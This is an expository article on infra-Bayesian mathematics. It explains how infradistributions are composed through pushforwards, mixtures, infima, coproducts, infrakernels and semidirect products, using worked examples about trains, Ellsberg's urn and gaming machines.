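# Composing infradistributions: pushforwards, infrakernels, semidirect products and the infradistribution monad

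## How probabilities are composed, and what infradistributions change

An infradistribution represents a belief in which only some of the uncertainty has probabilities attached. It gives each payoff the lowest average consistent with that belief, whereas a probability distribution gives the average itself. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, who posts as Diffractor, developed the theory from 2020 onward. It is the basis of infra-Bayesianism, their account of how a learner should reason when the world is too complicated for any of the learner's hypotheses to describe fully.

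Appel wrote most of the text and worked out the proofs, and he credits Kosoy with almost all of the ideas and theorems. The podcast host Filan (2021), introducing an interview with Kosoy, likewise described the posts as her sequence, with Appel as co-author. Kosoy and Appel found precedents for parts of the theory only after reaching the same ideas themselves. Statisticians had long studied sets of probability distributions, called "credal sets", in the field of imprecise probability, and the mathematician Shige Peng had written a book on nonlinear expectations. *infra-Bayesianism*, a short entry in the mathematical wiki nLab, describes infradistributions as a generalisation of credal sets, which in turn generalise probability distributions. The new part is a second number attached to each distribution, which keeps plans consistent when evidence comes in.

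People usually build complex beliefs from simpler ones. For example, a traveller's belief about tomorrow's journey combines a belief about the weather with beliefs about the trains in each kind of weather. Probability theory has a few operations for combining beliefs this way, and each has a worst-case counterpart, though the counterpart doesn't always behave like the original.

### The ordinary tools

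A probability distribution μ on a finite set X of outcomes gives each outcome x a weight μ(x) of at least 0, and the weights sum to 1. ΔX is the set of all such distributions. A payoff is a function f from X to the real numbers, and its expectation under μ is μ(f) = Σ μ(x)·f(x), summed over all x.

The pushforward turns a belief about x into a belief about g(x), for a function g from X to Y, by adding up the weights of all the outcomes that g sends to the same place:

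(g∗μ)(y) = Σ μ(x), over the x with g(x) = y.

If light rain has probability 0.2, heavy rain 0.1 and dry weather 0.7, and g maps both kinds of rain to "rain", then rain has probability 0.3. In terms of expectations, the rule is (g∗μ)(f) = μ(f∘g). The expected value of a payoff f on Y is the expectation under μ of applying g and then f.

A mixture averages several distributions μᵢ with weights ζᵢ that sum to 1:

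(Σ ζᵢμᵢ)(f) = Σ ζᵢ·μᵢ(f).

One forecaster gives rain a probability of 0.5, another 0.1. A traveller who trusts them equally arrives at 0.3 again.

A Markov kernel from X to Y is a function k from X to ΔY, that is, one distribution over Y for every outcome in X. Suppose the train is late with probability 0.5 in the rain and 0.1 when it is dry. A first-stage belief μ and a kernel k together determine a joint distribution over pairs:

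(μ⋉k)(x, y) = μ(x)·k(x)(y).

With a 0.3 chance of rain, "rain and late" has probability 0.15, "rain and on time" 0.15, "dry and late" 0.07 and "dry and on time" 0.63. The pushforward along the map that drops the weather gives the overall chance of a late train, 0.15 + 0.07 = 0.22.

When the kernel ignores its input and returns the same distribution ν every time, the joint distribution is the independent product:

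(μ×ν)(x, y) = μ(x)·ν(y).

Here, averaging over y and then x gives the same result as averaging over x and then y, because finite sums commute. This relies on the linearity of expectation, which infradistributions do not require.

### Monads, with distributions as the example

Category theory uses monads to describe in general how such operations fit together. A monad on sets is a construction T that sends every set X to a set TX and every function from X to Y to a function from TX to TY, respecting identities and composition. It also has, for each set X, a unit function from X to TX and a multiplication function from TTX to TX. Relabelling outcomes before applying either function must give the same result as relabelling them afterwards.

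For distributions, TX is ΔX, and a function g acts by pushforward. One adjustment is necessary. As soon as X has two points ΔX is infinite, so the construction has to allow infinite sets, with each distribution putting weight on only finitely many points. The unit sends x to δₓ, the distribution that is certain of x. The multiplication flattens a distribution P over distributions into a single one:

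flat(P)(x) = Σ P(p)·p(x), over the distributions p that P gives weight to.

In the earlier example, the traveller's equal trust in two forecasts is a distribution over distributions, and flattening it gives a 0.3 chance of rain.

The three laws are these:

1. Certainty about a belief flattens to that belief: flat(δₚ) = p.
2. A belief about certainties flattens to the same belief: if one replaces every outcome x in p by δₓ and then flattens, the result is p.
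3. With three levels of belief, it makes no difference whether one flattens the outer two first or the inner two first.

For the third law, suppose the traveller tosses a fair coin to decide between trusting the forecasters equally and trusting only the second. Flattening the inner levels first gives chances of rain of 0.3 and 0.1, whose average is 0.2. Flattening the outer levels first leaves a weight of 0.25 on the first forecaster and 0.75 on the second, so the chance of rain is again 0.25·0.5 + 0.75·0.1 = 0.2.

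Every monad has a Kleisli category. Its objects are sets, and its arrows from X to Y are the functions from X to TY. For distributions those functions are the Markov kernels. The identity arrow is the unit, and to compose a kernel k from X to Y with a kernel l from Y to Z one pushes k(x) forward through l and flattens:

(k then l)(x)(z) = Σ k(x)(y)·l(y)(z), over all y.

On finite sets this is matrix multiplication. If a late train causes a missed connection with probability 0.6 and an on-time train never does, the chance of missing the connection is 0.5·0.6 = 0.3 in the rain and 0.1·0.6 = 0.06 when it is dry. The first two laws make the unit work as an identity. The third makes composition associative, so the result of a chain of stages doesn't depend on how they are bracketed.

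### Murphy and the worst-case expectation

Suppose now that the railway says only that the chance of a late train is between 0.1 and 0.5. It doesn't say how often the chance is near one end or the other. A traveller could invent a distribution over the range, but the information doesn't support any particular one. This is usually called Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight.

One way to value payoffs in this situation is to take the lowest expectation that any distribution in the range allows. For a set C of distributions,

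h(f) = inf μ(f), over the μ in C,

where inf is the infimum, the greatest lower bound (for a finite list, simply the minimum). A ticket that pays 1 if the train is on time has the value 0.5, because the worst chance of punctuality is 0.5. A ticket that pays 1 if the train is late has the value 0.1. Yet the two tickets together pay exactly 1 whatever happens, so their joint value is 1, not 0.6. The distribution that is worst for one ticket is best for the other, and only one distribution can hold at a time.

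Kosoy and Appel describe the worst distribution as the choice of an adversary called Murphy, who sees the payoff and then picks from the distributions the belief allows. Murphy is only a mnemonic for the "inf" in the formula, and Appel has had to correct readers who reasoned about Murphy as a real opponent whose resources might be worth destroying. Murphy chooses a distribution, not an outcome, so the value of the first ticket is 0.5 even though its worst outcome, a late train, has a payoff of 0.

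Kosoy uses the worst case because it provides guarantees. If the true distribution lies in C, the expected payoff is at least h(f). For a learner with suitable hypotheses, this becomes a long-run guarantee that whenever one of the hypotheses is true of the world, the learner does at least as well as that hypothesis warrants. Best-case reasoning would give a theory with much the same structure but no such lower bound. If the true distribution lies outside C, worst-case reasoning gives no guarantee either.

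### Why a belief needs a reward term

Sets of distributions would be enough if they never had to be updated on observations. If one candidate distribution gives an observation a probability of 0.5 and another gives it 0.01, rescaling each separately to a total of 1 after the observation would discard the fact that the first assigned it fifty times the probability. Kosoy and Appel therefore leave the scale in place. Each distribution becomes a measure, a set of nonnegative weights whose total need not be 1. In this example, the totals are 0.5 and 0.01.

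They use a small game to show that this repair is not sufficient. The player sees the result of a fair coin toss and says "heads" or "tails". The player has Knightian uncertainty about which of two payment schemes applies. Under COPY, the player gets 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. Under REVERSE HEADS, the player gets 0.5 whatever they say if the coin shows tails; if it shows heads, saying "tails" earns 1 and saying "heads" earns 0.

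Before the toss, a player who plans to always say "tails" expects 0.5 under COPY and 0.75 under REVERSE HEADS, so the worst case is 0.5. A player who plans to name the coin's true side expects 1 under COPY but 0.25 under REVERSE HEADS. Always saying "tails" is the better plan because its worst case is higher.

Then the coin shows heads. Both schemes gave this the same probability, so a player who discards the other branch still can't rule out either scheme. Saying "heads" earns 1 under one scheme and 0 under the other, and saying "tails" earns the reverse, so the worst case is 0 either way. The player no longer prefers "tails", despite having learned nothing about which scheme is in force.

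The missing information is the value of the discarded branch. The player planned to say "tails" on tails, so that branch contributed 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 under COPY and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 under REVERSE HEADS. We weight the heads branch by its probability, 0.5, and add these amounts back. "Heads" is then worth 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 under COPY and 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 under REVERSE HEADS. "Tails" is worth 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 under COPY and 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75 under REVERSE HEADS. The worst cases are 0.25 for "heads" and 0.5 for "tails", the same as before the toss, so "tails" is again the better choice.

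The theory therefore uses a pair (m, b), which Kosoy and Appel call an affine measure, or a-measure. The measure m gives the weights of the outcomes that are still possible, and the number b, which is at least 0, records reward already secured elsewhere. The pair's value for a payoff f is m(f) + b. Keeping track of both m and b allows an update rule under which a plan that looked best beforehand still looks best when it is time to carry it out.

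A player who has seen heads might reasonably ask why the view from before the toss should still count. Kosoy grants that a person may have grounds to trust later reasoning over earlier reasoning, but points out that the same objection applies to Bayes' rule, which also ties present beliefs to past ones. She also argues that learning theory's guarantees are about performance as judged from the starting point, so an algorithm built to achieve them should stay consistent with the view from that point.

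### One object in two forms

In the general definition, X can be infinite but must be a Polish space, meaning that it admits a complete metric and has a countable dense subset. Finite sets, the natural numbers and the real line all qualify. Payoffs are bounded continuous functions from X to the real numbers. If X is finite, this includes every real-valued function on X. The distance d(f, f′) between two payoffs is the largest gap between their values at the same point, the supremum of |f(x) − f′(x)| over all x in X.

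In its functional form, an infradistribution over X is a function h that sends each payoff to a real number and meets five conditions:

1. Monotonicity: if f′ ≥ f everywhere, then h(f′) ≥ h(f).
2. Concavity: h(pf + (1−p)f′) ≥ p·h(f) + (1−p)·h(f′) for every p between 0 and 1.
3. Normalisation: h(0) = 0 and h(1) = 1, where 0 and 1 stand for the constant payoffs.
4. Lipschitz continuity: there is a finite number L such that |h(f) − h(f′)| ≤ L·d(f, f′) for all f and f′.
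5. Compact almost-support: for every ε > 0 there is a compact set C in X such that, whenever f and f′ agree on C, |h(f) − h(f′)| ≤ ε·d(f, f′).

An ordinary expectation meets all five and is also linear. Once Murphy has a choice, linearity weakens to concavity, which means that a blend of two payoffs is worth at least the same blend of their values, as with the two railway tickets.

The fifth condition holds automatically on any compact space, including any finite set. On other spaces, it limits how much ignorance a belief can contain. Complete ignorance about a natural number, h(f) = inf f(n) over all n, fails it. For any finite set C of natural numbers, the constant payoff 1 agrees on C with the payoff that is 1 on C and 0 elsewhere, yet h assigns them the values 1 and 0. Ordinary distributions obey a similar restriction, which is why there is no uniform distribution on the natural numbers.

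The set form describes Murphy's options directly. Here an infradistribution is a set H of a-measures that is closed and convex, and that contains (m, b′) whenever it contains (m, b) and b′ > b. The measures m that occur in it must all lie in some compact set. Normalisation becomes a condition on totals: every (m, b) in H has m(1) + b ≥ 1, at least one attains equality, and at least one has b = 0. The passage from set to functional is

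h(f) = inf m(f) + b, over the (m, b) in H.

The two forms are equivalent because every such H yields an h that meets the five conditions, and every such h comes from exactly one such H. Kosoy and Appel call this correspondence LF-duality, after Legendre and Fenchel. Uniqueness depends on the closure conditions, since many smaller sets of a-measures give the same h. Adding mixtures of existing a-measures, their limits, or copies with a higher reward never lets Murphy reach a lower value, so H is the largest set that gives h. In practice, one lists a few a-measures and leaves the rest implicit. The space of all infradistributions over X is written □X.

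### Crisp, C-additive, Lipschitz

Four beliefs about the train show how far an infradistribution can differ from a set of probabilities. The payoff is f₁ if the train is on time and f₂ if it is late, and the triple (weight on time, weight late; reward) denotes an a-measure.

| Belief | Murphy's options | h(f) | Crisp | C-additive | Lipschitz constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | (0.9, 0.1; 0), (0.5, 0.5; 0) | min(0.9f₁ + 0.1f₂, 0.5f₁ + 0.5f₂) | yes | yes | 1 |
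| Fee | (0.5, 0.5; 0), (0.2, 0.8; 0.1) | min(0.5f₁ + 0.5f₂, 0.2f₁ + 0.8f₂ + 0.1) | no | yes | 1 |
| Cap | (0.5, 0.5; 0), (0, 0.5; 0.5) | 0.5·min(f₁, 1) + 0.5f₂ | no | no | 1 |
| Double weight | (0.5, 0.5; 0), (2, 0; 0) | min(0.5f₁ + 0.5f₂, 2f₁) | no | no | 2 |

An infradistribution is crisp if h(c + af) = c + a·h(f) for every constant c and every a ≥ 0. Equivalently, the a-measures that matter to Murphy, those whose reward cannot be lowered without leaving H, all have total weight 1 and reward 0. Crisp infradistributions are therefore the credal sets of imprecise probability, and the published range of delays is one of them.

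An infradistribution h is C-additive if h(c) = c for every constant c. Equivalently, h(c + f) = c + h(f), so a sure gain of c adds exactly c to the value. In the set representation, every option that matters has total weight 1 but may carry any reward. In the Fee belief, Murphy may switch to a gloomier distribution but must pay the traveller 0.1 to do so. A ticket that pays 1 for punctuality is worth 0.3, since switching lowers its expected payoff by more than the fee. A ticket that pays 0.1 is worth 0.05 rather than 0.03, because Murphy would lose more from the fee than he would gain by switching. Scaling therefore fails, and the belief is not crisp. C-additivity matters for composition because it lets one build a joint belief from two stages and then recover the first stage intact.

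The Lipschitz constant, the smallest L that satisfies the fourth condition, is the largest factor by which h can magnify a change in the payoff. It equals the largest total weight among the options that matter. Under the Double weight belief, the payoff f₁ = 0.1, f₂ = 1 has the value 0.2, and raising f₁ by 0.1 raises the value to 0.4. Appel remarks that a total below 1 can naturally be read as some chance of never drawing from the distribution, while a total above 1 is harder to interpret. A total above 1 also causes trouble in long chains, where constants above 1 can multiply from stage to stage.

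### Two versions of the theory

Kosoy and Appel first developed the theory for compact metric spaces and payoffs between 0 and 1. They later extended it to Polish spaces and all bounded payoffs, which is the version defined above. A single belief in the first version can correspond to several in the second, as the Cap belief shows. When both payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the cap has no effect and h(f) is 0.5f₁ + 0.5f₂, the expectation for a fair coin. But for a constant payoff of 2, the Cap belief gives 1.5, while the fair coin gives 2.

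In the first version, H also contains signed measures, which have some negative weights, as long as the reward b is large enough to cover the negative part. For example, the pair (−0.5, 0; 0.5) has value 0.5 − 0.5f₁, which cannot fall below 0 while f₁ is at most 1. Adding this pair to the fair coin (0.5, 0.5; 0) produces the Cap belief's second option, so that option already belongs to the fair coin's set. With unrestricted payoffs, adding the pair can lower the value, and the later version needs only a-measures.

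Appel reports that he made the change reluctantly, after trying for a month to get combinations such as the free product (the least informative joint belief with two given marginals) to behave well for payoffs between 0 and 1. The drawback is that sending 0 to 0 and 1 to 1, a natural normalisation when those are the worst and best payoffs available, becomes arbitrary when payoffs have no upper or lower limit.

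Theorems do not always carry over from one version to the other, and C-additivity is the clearest example. With payoffs between 0 and 1, the condition h(c) = c is much weaker than the rule for pulling out constants, h(f + c) = h(f) + c. Let Murphy choose between (0.5, 0.5; 0) and (0, 0.8; 0.2). Every constant c up to 1 keeps its value, because 0.8c + 0.2 is never less than c. But the payoff f₁ = 0.5, f₂ = 0 is worth 0.2, and adding 0.5 to both entries raises its value only to 0.6, not 0.7. In the later version, h(2) = 1.8, so even h(c) = c fails. So when Kosoy and Appel compose infinitely many stages, they assume C-additivity for unrestricted payoffs, whereas for payoffs between 0 and 1 a condition slightly weaker than a Lipschitz constant of 1 is enough. Appel also returned to payoffs between 0 and 1 for one of his results on the infradistribution monad.

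## An urn of unknown composition: pushforward and mixture

An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. The economist Daniel Ellsberg described this urn in 1961 because many people bet on it in a way that no single probability distribution explains. They would rather bet on red than on black, which suggests that they give black a probability below 1/3. But they would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", which suggests that they give black a probability above 1/3.

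An infradistribution accounts for both choices. The chance of red is 1/3, the chance of black is some number t between 0 and 2/3, and yellow has the remaining 2/3 − t. Murphy picks t, and he does best by putting the whole 2/3 on whichever of the two colours pays less:

h(f) = (1/3)·f_red + (2/3)·min(f_black, f_yellow).

A ticket that pays 1 on red is worth 1/3, and a ticket on black is worth 0. A ticket on "black or yellow" is worth 2/3, while one on "red or yellow" is worth 1/3.

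In set form, Murphy's options are the a-measures (1/3, t, 2/3 − t; 0) and copies of these with a higher reward. The urn has only 61 possible compositions, one for each number of black balls, and taking the convex hull adds mixtures of them without changing any value. The options that determine the values have total weight 1 and reward 0, so the belief is crisp.

### Pushing the belief through the rules of a game

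Suppose that a red or black ball wins and a yellow ball loses. These rules are a map g from the three colours to the two results. A payoff f on results becomes the payoff f∘g on colours, which pays f_win for red and black and f_lose for yellow. The pushforward gives f the value that h gives to f∘g:

(g∗h)(f) = h(f∘g) = (1/3)·f_win + (2/3)·min(f_win, f_lose).

A ticket on winning is worth 1/3 and a ticket on losing is worth 0, so the probability of winning lies in [1/3, 1].

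On sets, the pushforward turns each a-measure (m, b) into (g∗m, b), where g∗m is the ordinary pushforward, which nLab's *pushforward measure* defines for measures in general. The reward b is not tied to any particular outcome, so the pushforward does not change it. The option (1/3, t, 2/3 − t; 0) becomes (1/3 + t, 2/3 − t; 0), and the chance of winning still ranges from 1/3 to 1. The two forms agree because (g∗m)(f) + b = m(f∘g) + b for every option, so Murphy minimises over the same numbers in both.

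How much ambiguity remains depends on the map. If we only ask whether the ball is red, black and yellow always have the same payoff, so Murphy's choice of t has no effect. The pushforward is then an ordinary distribution, with probability 1/3 for "red" and 2/3 for "not red". The map g keeps the ambiguity but loses the fact that red has a probability of exactly 1/3. The pullback doesn't recover that fact. It takes a belief about results to the least informative belief about colours that would produce it.

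Rules can also come in stages. Suppose red earns a large prize, black a small prize and yellow nothing, and a second rule counts either prize as a win. Let g₁ take colours to prizes and g₂ take prizes to results. The first push gives the large prize a chance of 1/3 and the small prize a chance of t. The second adds them, which gives 1/3 + t, just as pushing along g did. In general,

(g₂∗(g₁∗h))(f) = (g₁∗h)(f∘g₂) = h(f∘g₂∘g₁) = ((g₂∘g₁)∗h)(f).

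The identity map also leaves every belief unchanged. The construction □ therefore respects identities and composition, as a monad must.

On an infinite space, g has to be continuous, because an infradistribution is defined only for continuous payoffs and f∘g may jump if g does. If we allowed g to jump and moved the a-measures directly, pushing in stages could give the wrong answer. For example, let X consist of 0 and the fractions 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, with Murphy free to choose any point. Let g₁ send 0 to 1 and fix the fractions, and let g₂ send 0 to "lose" and every fraction to "win". Under the composite map every point wins, so a ticket on winning is worth 1. In two stages, the first push leaves only the fractions, but the set of options has to be closed and the fractions approach 0, so 0 becomes an option again. The second push sends 0 to "lose", so the ticket is worth 0.

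Appel considered a version of the theory that allows discontinuous payoffs. It would need measures that are only finitely additive, meaning that the weights of infinitely many disjoint sets need not add up to the weight of their union. He thought this version could probably work, but he expected subtle technical problems and kept to continuous payoffs.

### A coin chooses the urn

Now put a second urn beside the first, one that wins exactly half the time, and let a fair coin decide which urn the player draws from. Write h₁ for the belief about winning with the first urn and h₂ for the belief about winning with the second. The mixture averages their values, using the distribution ζ over urns:

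(E_ζ h)(f) = E_ζ(hᵢ(f)).

With the fair coin this is

½h₁(f) + ½h₂(f) = (5/12)·f_win + (1/4)·f_lose + (1/3)·min(f_win, f_lose).

A ticket on winning is worth 5/12, which is half of 1/3 plus half of 1/2. A ticket on losing is worth 1/4, so the probability of winning lies in [5/12, 3/4]. This interval is half as wide as the first urn's, because Murphy has influence only when the coin selects that urn.

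On sets, the mixture is a weighted Minkowski sum. We take one a-measure from each set, multiply each by its urn's weight and add the two together. The mixture consists of every a-measure that we can make in this way:

½H₁ + ½H₂ = {½(m₁, b₁) + ½(m₂, b₂), with (m₁, b₁) in H₁ and (m₂, b₂) in H₂}.

If the first urn gives a win with probability p, the sum gives a win with probability ½p + ¼, which ranges from 5/12 to 3/4 as p ranges from 1/3 to 1. Rewards shrink by the same factor as the measures, so a reward of 0.1 attached to an option in H₁ would contribute 0.05.

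Murphy chooses separately for each urn. If the second urn's chance of winning could be anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6, he could choose the worst case for both urns, and a ticket on winning would be worth ½·(1/3) + ½·0.4 = 11/30. Because the choices are separate, the lowest possible sum is the sum of the lowest possible terms, so the set form matches the functional form.

Mixing beliefs about colours and then applying the rules of the game gives the same result as applying the rules to each urn and then mixing. Both procedures give a payoff f the value E_ζ(hᵢ(f∘g)). Mixture is a special case of pushing a belief through an infrakernel, an operation that also allows for uncertainty about the coin's bias.

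### Murphy chooses the urn

If there is no coin and the player knows nothing about how the urn is selected, Murphy picks the urn as well as its contents. The value of a payoff is then the lower of the two urns' values:

inf(h₁, h₂)(f) = min(h₁(f), h₂(f)).

A ticket on winning is worth 1/3 and a ticket on losing is worth 0, so the chance of winning ranges over [1/3, 1], as it does for the first urn. The range is the same because taking the infimum corresponds to taking the union of the sets H₁ and H₂, and the second urn's chance of 1/2 already lies inside the first urn's range.

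The union is usually not convex, so we take its convex hull. If one urn wins with probability 0.2 and the other with probability 0.6, Murphy can choose either urn, and the convex hull adds every probability in between. These additions again leave every value unchanged. A fair coin between the two urns would instead give a probability of exactly 0.4. For any pair of urns, a payoff's value under the infimum is never higher than its value under the mixture.

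The name "infimum" comes from Appel's ordering of beliefs, in which h is above h′ if h gives every payoff at least as high a value as h′ does. More informative beliefs are higher in this ordering. Kosoy prefers to order beliefs by Murphy's sets, with larger sets higher, so the same operation is a supremum in her ordering.

The infimum keeps no record of which urn the ball came from. The coproduct does. It is a belief over the disjoint union X + Y, which contains a labelled copy of every outcome in X and every outcome in Y. For the two urns, the outcomes are "first urn, win", "first urn, lose", "second urn, win" and "second urn, lose". Let i_X and i_Y be the maps that attach the labels. The coproduct is the infimum of the two labelled beliefs:

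h₁⊕h₂ = inf(i_X∗(h₁), i_Y∗(h₂)).

A payoff can now depend on the urn. Suppose a ticket pays 1 for a win with the first urn and 0.5 for a win with the second. It is worth 1/3 with the first urn and 1/4 with the second, so Murphy chooses the second. A ticket that pays 1 whenever the ball comes from the first urn is worth 0, as is the corresponding ticket for the second. The coproduct is the right belief for someone who knows what to expect from each urn but has no idea which one is in use. Pushing it forward along the map that removes the labels gives the infimum.

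### Which properties survive

All the beliefs about the urns are crisp because pushforward, mixture and infimum each produce a crisp belief from crisp ones. These operations also preserve C-additivity and a Lipschitz constant of at most 1.

Kosoy and Appel track three further properties:

- A homogeneous infradistribution satisfies h(af) = a·h(f) for every a ≥ 0. The options that matter to Murphy all have reward 0.
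- A cohomogeneous one satisfies h(1 + af) = 1 − a + a·h(1 + f) for every a ≥ 0. For each option that matters, the total weight and the reward add up to 1. The Cap belief about the train is an example.
- A sharp one lets Murphy choose any outcome from a compact set C, so that h(f) is the lowest value of f on C.

Pushforward and infimum preserve all three, and so does the coproduct, because it combines them. Mixture preserves the first two but not sharpness. Certainty of a win and certainty of a loss are both sharp, but a fair coin between them gives ½f_win + ½f_lose, which is not the minimum of f over any set of outcomes.

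C-additivity is preserved because a constant payoff c is still c after composition with g, and the average and minimum of several copies of c are both c. Homogeneity is preserved because scaling the payoff by a ≥ 0 scales the result of each operation by a. Crispness is then preserved too, because a belief is crisp exactly when it is both homogeneous and C-additive. All the ingredients need the property, though. For example, an equal mixture of the Fee belief about the train and an ordinary fair coin is C-additive but not crisp, since Murphy's switch to the gloomier distribution still adds a fee of 0.05 to the expected payoff.

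### Infinitely many urns

A mixture of finitely many infradistributions is always an infradistribution. For infinitely many, there is an extra condition. If hᵢ has weight ζᵢ and Lipschitz constant λᵢ, the expected Lipschitz constant Σ ζᵢλᵢ must be finite. Here is a mixture that fails:

For n = 1, 2, 3, …, let hₙ(f) = min(½f_win + ½f_lose, 2ⁿ·f_win), and let hₙ have weight 2⁻ⁿ in the mixture. If f_win = −1 and f_lose = 0, then hₙ(f) = −2ⁿ, and the mixture's value would be −1 − 1 − 1 − …, which is not a real number.

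Each hₙ is an infradistribution with a Lipschitz constant of 2ⁿ, so each adds 2⁻ⁿ·2ⁿ = 1 to the expected constant, which is therefore infinite. Restricting payoffs to [0, 1] would keep the values finite, but the mixture would still have no Lipschitz constant. If f_lose = 1, raising f_win from 0 to 2⁻ᵏ raises the mixture's value by more than k·2⁻ᵏ, and k can be as large as we like. The individual constants can grow without limit if the weights fall fast enough. For example, with weights of 3·4⁻ⁿ, the expected constant is 3 and the mixture exists.

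The infimum of an infinite family is an infradistribution if the members share a bound on their Lipschitz constants and share compact almost-supports, meaning that for each ε a single compact set works for all of them. Bounding only the average Lipschitz constant is not enough, because Murphy can pick any member. For example, the beliefs "the number is certainly n", for every natural number n, all have a Lipschitz constant of 1, but no single compact set works for all of them. Their infimum is complete ignorance about a natural number, which isn't an infradistribution. A mixture of them is an infradistribution, because it is an ordinary probability distribution.

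### Why the results are infradistributions

Kosoy and Appel checked monotonicity, concavity, normalisation and Lipschitz continuity for pushforwards and mixtures on compact spaces, and the same arguments work here. Composing payoffs with g preserves their order and their convex combinations, and averaging preserves the inequalities. A pushforward's Lipschitz constant is at most the original's, because f∘g and f′∘g never differ by more than f and f′ do. The infimum is concave because min(a + b, c + d) ≥ min(a, c) + min(b, d).

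Moving to Polish spaces added the compact almost-support condition, so most of the new work is finding a suitable compact set for each ε > 0.

For a pushforward, let C be such a set for h. Its image g(C) is compact because g is continuous. If f and f′ agree on g(C), then f∘g and f′∘g agree on C, so their values under h differ by at most ε·d(f∘g, f′∘g), which is no more than ε·d(f, f′).

For an infinite mixture, because the expected Lipschitz constant is finite, we can choose n so that the terms ζᵢλᵢ beyond the nth add up to less than ε/2. Each of the first n beliefs has a compact set that works for ε/2, and the union of these n sets is compact. If f and f′ agree on the union, the first n beliefs contribute at most (ε/2)·d(f, f′) to the difference in value. The remaining beliefs contribute at most the same amount, however f and f′ differ outside the union.

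For the infimum of h₁ and h₂, the union of their compact sets works. If the same belief gives the lower value for both payoffs, the bound is immediate. Otherwise, suppose h₁ is lower for f and h₂ is lower for f′. The difference between the two infima is h₁(f) − h₂(f′), which lies between h₁(f) − h₁(f′) and h₂(f) − h₂(f′). Both of these are at most ε·d(f, f′) in absolute value, so the difference between the infima is too.

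## A two-stage experiment: infrakernels and the semidirect product

A coin of known bias selects the urn in a mixture, while Murphy selects it in an infimum. Many cases fall between the two. Suppose an attendant in a gaming hall assigns each player to machine a or machine b. The player knows that the attendant picks a with probability between 0.3 and 0.6, that a wins with probability between 0.2 and 0.5, and that b wins with probability between 0.4 and 0.9.

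The belief about the machine is

h(f) = min(0.3f_a + 0.7f_b, 0.6f_a + 0.4f_b).

The belief about the result depends on which machine it is:

K(a)(f) = min(0.2f_win + 0.8f_lose, 0.5f_win + 0.5f_lose),

K(b)(f) = min(0.4f_win + 0.6f_lose, 0.9f_win + 0.1f_lose).

So K is a function from machines to infradistributions over results. It acts like a Markov kernel, except that Murphy still has a choice after the machine is known. Kosoy and Appel call such a function an infrakernel if it meets three conditions, which all hold automatically when both spaces are finite.

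### Murphy works backwards

The semidirect product h⋉K is the joint belief about the machine and the result:

(h⋉K)(f) = h(λx.K(x)(λy.f(x, y))).

Here λy.f(x, y) is the function that sends y to f(x, y) with x fixed. For each machine x, K(x) gives the lowest value that Murphy can force once the player is at x. These values form a payoff on machines, and h gives the lowest value of that payoff. Game theorists call this backward induction, which solves the last move first and then uses its value as the payoff of the move before.

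Suppose a ticket pays 1 if the player wins on machine a or loses on machine b. On a, Murphy makes a win as unlikely as he can, so the ticket is worth 0.2 there. On b, he makes a loss as unlikely as he can, so it is worth 0.1. Murphy therefore prefers the player to use b and sets the chance of a to 0.3. Overall, the ticket is worth 0.3·0.2 + 0.7·0.1 = 0.13.

The same steps give the values of three other tickets:

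| Ticket pays 1 for | Value on a | Value on b | Murphy's chance of a | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| winning on a or losing on b | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.13 |
| losing on a or winning on b | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.43 |
| winning on either machine | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.28 |
| losing on either machine | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.22 |

Murphy's first move depends on what he can do with his second. When the ticket pays for any win, he sends the player to *a* more often, because there he can hold the chance of winning down to 0.2.

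As with the two railway tickets, the parts are worth less separately than together. A ticket that pays only for a win on a is worth 0.3·0.2 = 0.06, and one that pays only for a loss on b is worth 0.4·0.1 = 0.04. These add up to 0.10, while a single ticket that pays in both cases is worth 0.13.

### Three conditions on infinite spaces

If X or Y is infinite, an arbitrary function K from X to □Y may not give a joint belief at all. An infrakernel meets these conditions:

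1. Bounded Lipschitz constants: a single number L_K is a Lipschitz constant for every K(x).
2. Pointwise convergence: if xₙ converges to x, then K(xₙ)(f) converges to K(x)(f) for every payoff f.
3. Shared compact almost-supports: for every compact set C in X and every ε > 0, some compact set in Y is an ε-almost-support of K(x) for every x in C. That is, if two payoffs f and f′ agree on this set, their values under K(x) differ by at most ε·d(f, f′).

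The first condition rules out the family hₙ(f) = min(½f_win + ½f_lose, 2ⁿ·f_win) from the discussion of infinitely many urns. Let X be the natural numbers and K(n) = hₙ. The payoff f_win = −1, f_lose = 0 has the value −2ⁿ at n, so the first stage would have to evaluate an unbounded payoff, but infradistributions are defined only for bounded ones. An infrakernel has to work with every first-stage belief, so its Lipschitz constants need a single bound for all x, whereas a mixture needs only a finite expected Lipschitz constant.

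The second condition rules out, for example, a machine with a dial that can point to any x between 0 and 1, and that always wins if x > 0 and always loses if x = 0. A ticket on winning is then worth 1 at every positive x and 0 at x = 0. This function is discontinuous at 0, so h cannot be applied to it, because h is defined only for continuous payoffs.

A weaker condition is sometimes enough. *proofs theorem 1*, on infinite chains of stages, requires only lower semicontinuity. This means that the value of a payoff at x may fall below its values at nearby points, but may not exceed the limit they approach. The dial still fails, because a ticket on losing is worth 0 at every positive x but 1 at x = 0. If Murphy can choose either result at x = 0, however, both tickets are worth 0 there and the condition holds. So Murphy's options may suddenly grow at a limit point, but not suddenly shrink. To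 compensate for the weaker condition, the proof requires every K(x) to have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 and to give each constant payoff c a value of at least c.

The third condition is harder to violate on its own, but a growing fee will do it. Let X consist of 0 and the fractions 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and let Y be the natural numbers including 0. At x = 0 the outcome is certainly 0. At x = 1/n, Murphy can either leave the outcome at 0 or pay n to move it to n:

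K(1/n)(f) = min(f(0), f(n) + n).

Every K(x) has a Lipschitz constant of 1. For any given payoff f, the fee eventually exceeds anything Murphy could gain by incurring it, so K(1/n)(f) equals f(0) for all large enough n, as the second condition requires.

Now let Murphy choose x freely, which he may do because X is compact. Any compact set in X×Y contains only finitely many values of y, so some n is larger than all of them. A payoff of 2n everywhere is worth 2n. If we lower it to 0 at the single point (1/n, n), Murphy chooses that point and incurs the fee, so the value falls to n. The two payoffs agree on the compact set, but their values differ by n, which is half the distance between the payoffs. No compact set is therefore an ε-almost-support for ε below ½, so the joint belief is not an infradistribution.

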